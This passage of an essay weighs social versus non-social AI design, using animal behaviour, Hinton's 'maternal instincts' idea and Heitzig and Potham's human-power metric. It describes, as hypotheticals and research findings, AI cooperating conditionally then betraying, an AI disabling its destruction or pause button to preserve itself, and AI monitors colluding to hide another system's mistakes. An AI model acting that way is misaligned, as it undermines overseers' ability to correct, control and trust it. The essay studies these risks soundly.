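These measures all work by reducing what an agent gains from control. A thoroughly non-social design would remove the concern for others that keeps Thorstad from robbing banks, and these measures do not replace it. Byrnes points out that people feel hunger, pain and curiosity and can still be excellent colleagues, because they also value kindness, friendship and following norms for their own sake. Sociopaths have those same feelings, but they do not become kind when others treat them well. They may cooperate to gain someone's trust and then betray that person when the situation changes. Byrnes expects an AI without built-in kindness to cooperate in the same conditional way.

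In the Hawk–Dove game, the threat of injury protects owners, but it might not deter a program with a backup. To respect ownership, such a program would need either to care about the owner or to face a penalty from someone else. Concern for the owner has the advantage of working even when nobody is watching.

Relationships can also restrain animals that show no obvious sympathy for each other. In the "dear enemy" effect, territorial animals are often less aggressive towards neighbours than towards strangers. A neighbour that already has a territory usually has less to gain from taking another than a stranger without one does, and neighbours that have fought before have some idea of who would win.

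Future meetings can make tolerance worthwhile. Suppose a squirrel could gain 3 units of food by raiding its neighbour's store, but the neighbour would then retaliate by taking 1 unit at every later meeting. If the probability of another meeting is always *w*, the squirrel can expect *w*/(1 − *w*) more meetings, so raiding gains it more food than it loses only if *w* is below 75%. Designing an AI never to meet the same partner twice prevents it from dominating anyone, but it also makes *w* zero, which removes this incentive to leave others alone.

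Non-social agents need not be ruthless. Many solitary mammals meet without fighting, but this may be because they have nothing at stake. Concern for others can restrain an agent even when it has a lot to gain. Such concern may explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in a situation where GPT-4o usually killed for it, though imitation would also explain the sharing.

Geoffrey Hinton wants to give AI more social feeling. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks AI will eventually become power-hungry enough to threaten people, and that companies should give it "maternal instincts" so that it protects us as a mother protects her baby. LeCun, the best-known advocate of the social-evolution view, replied that this was a simplified version of his own proposal, The Decoder reports. He therefore does not want a fully non-social AI either.

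### An AI that increases human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, suggest a form of concern for others that doesn't depend on affection. Their AI tries to increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have, without guessing which goals they do have. In the version they favour, it measures a person's power as

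W = log₂(V₁² + V₂² + V₃² + …)

where each V is the probability that the person would achieve one possible goal if they tried. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of 1. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has a power of 0, because each V is ½ and the four squares add up to 1. The measure therefore favours choices that people can rely on.

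The AI also has a reason to spread power around. In simplified form, it tries to minimize the sum of 1/2^W over all people, where W is a person's power. Two people with a power of 1 each give a sum of 1. If the AI reduced one person's power to 0, that person alone would contribute 1, so the sum would be above 1 however much power the other person gained. Reducing one person's power from 1 to 0 also can't lower the sum if the other person already has a power of more than 1. If the other person has less than 1, the AI could lower the sum by making that reduction and giving the other person enough power.

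Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door kept a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot, which did not know the goal, learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The design also uses "soft" maximisation, in which the robot chooses better actions more often but does not always choose the best one. This is meant to limit the damage if the measure of power leaves out something important.

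By design, this AI has a strong reason not to disempower people, but other kinds of control-seeking remain. Heitzig and Potham expect it to protect its own existence because it can't help people once it has been destroyed, just as Russell's robot couldn't deliver coffee. It would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that would permanently destroy it. If it judged itself helpful enough, it might disable the pause button too. It might also become more powerful than the people it served, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand.

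### Rivalry and collusion

Social motives can also start conflicts. Female bush Karoo rats attack unrelated neighbours more readily in the breeding season, probably to protect their young. An AI with maternal feelings for its own users might likewise fight another AI for hospital beds or computing time on their behalf, and Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother doesn't specify which people the AI would treat as its children. LeCun observes that parental instincts lead people to nurture the young of other species, even species they might otherwise eat, though many people who are fond of lambs still eat them.

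Allies also make agents better at controlling others. Teams of hiders locked up more boxes than a single hider did, and the young orangutan at Tuanan killed her rival only with a male's help. Loyalty between AI systems would be especially risky when one checks another, because the monitor might cover up the mistakes of a system it cared about. Reading about well-behaved AI may not reliably prevent this. In OpenAI's experiment, the copy that had read such documents did best of the three on a test of collusion between agents, but worst on a test that involved checking long documents.

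A monitor may therefore be safer without any attachment to other AI systems, while an agent that makes decisions about people's lives may be safer if it cares about those people. Neither needs a drive for status, but a rule that all AI should be non-social would suit only the monitor.
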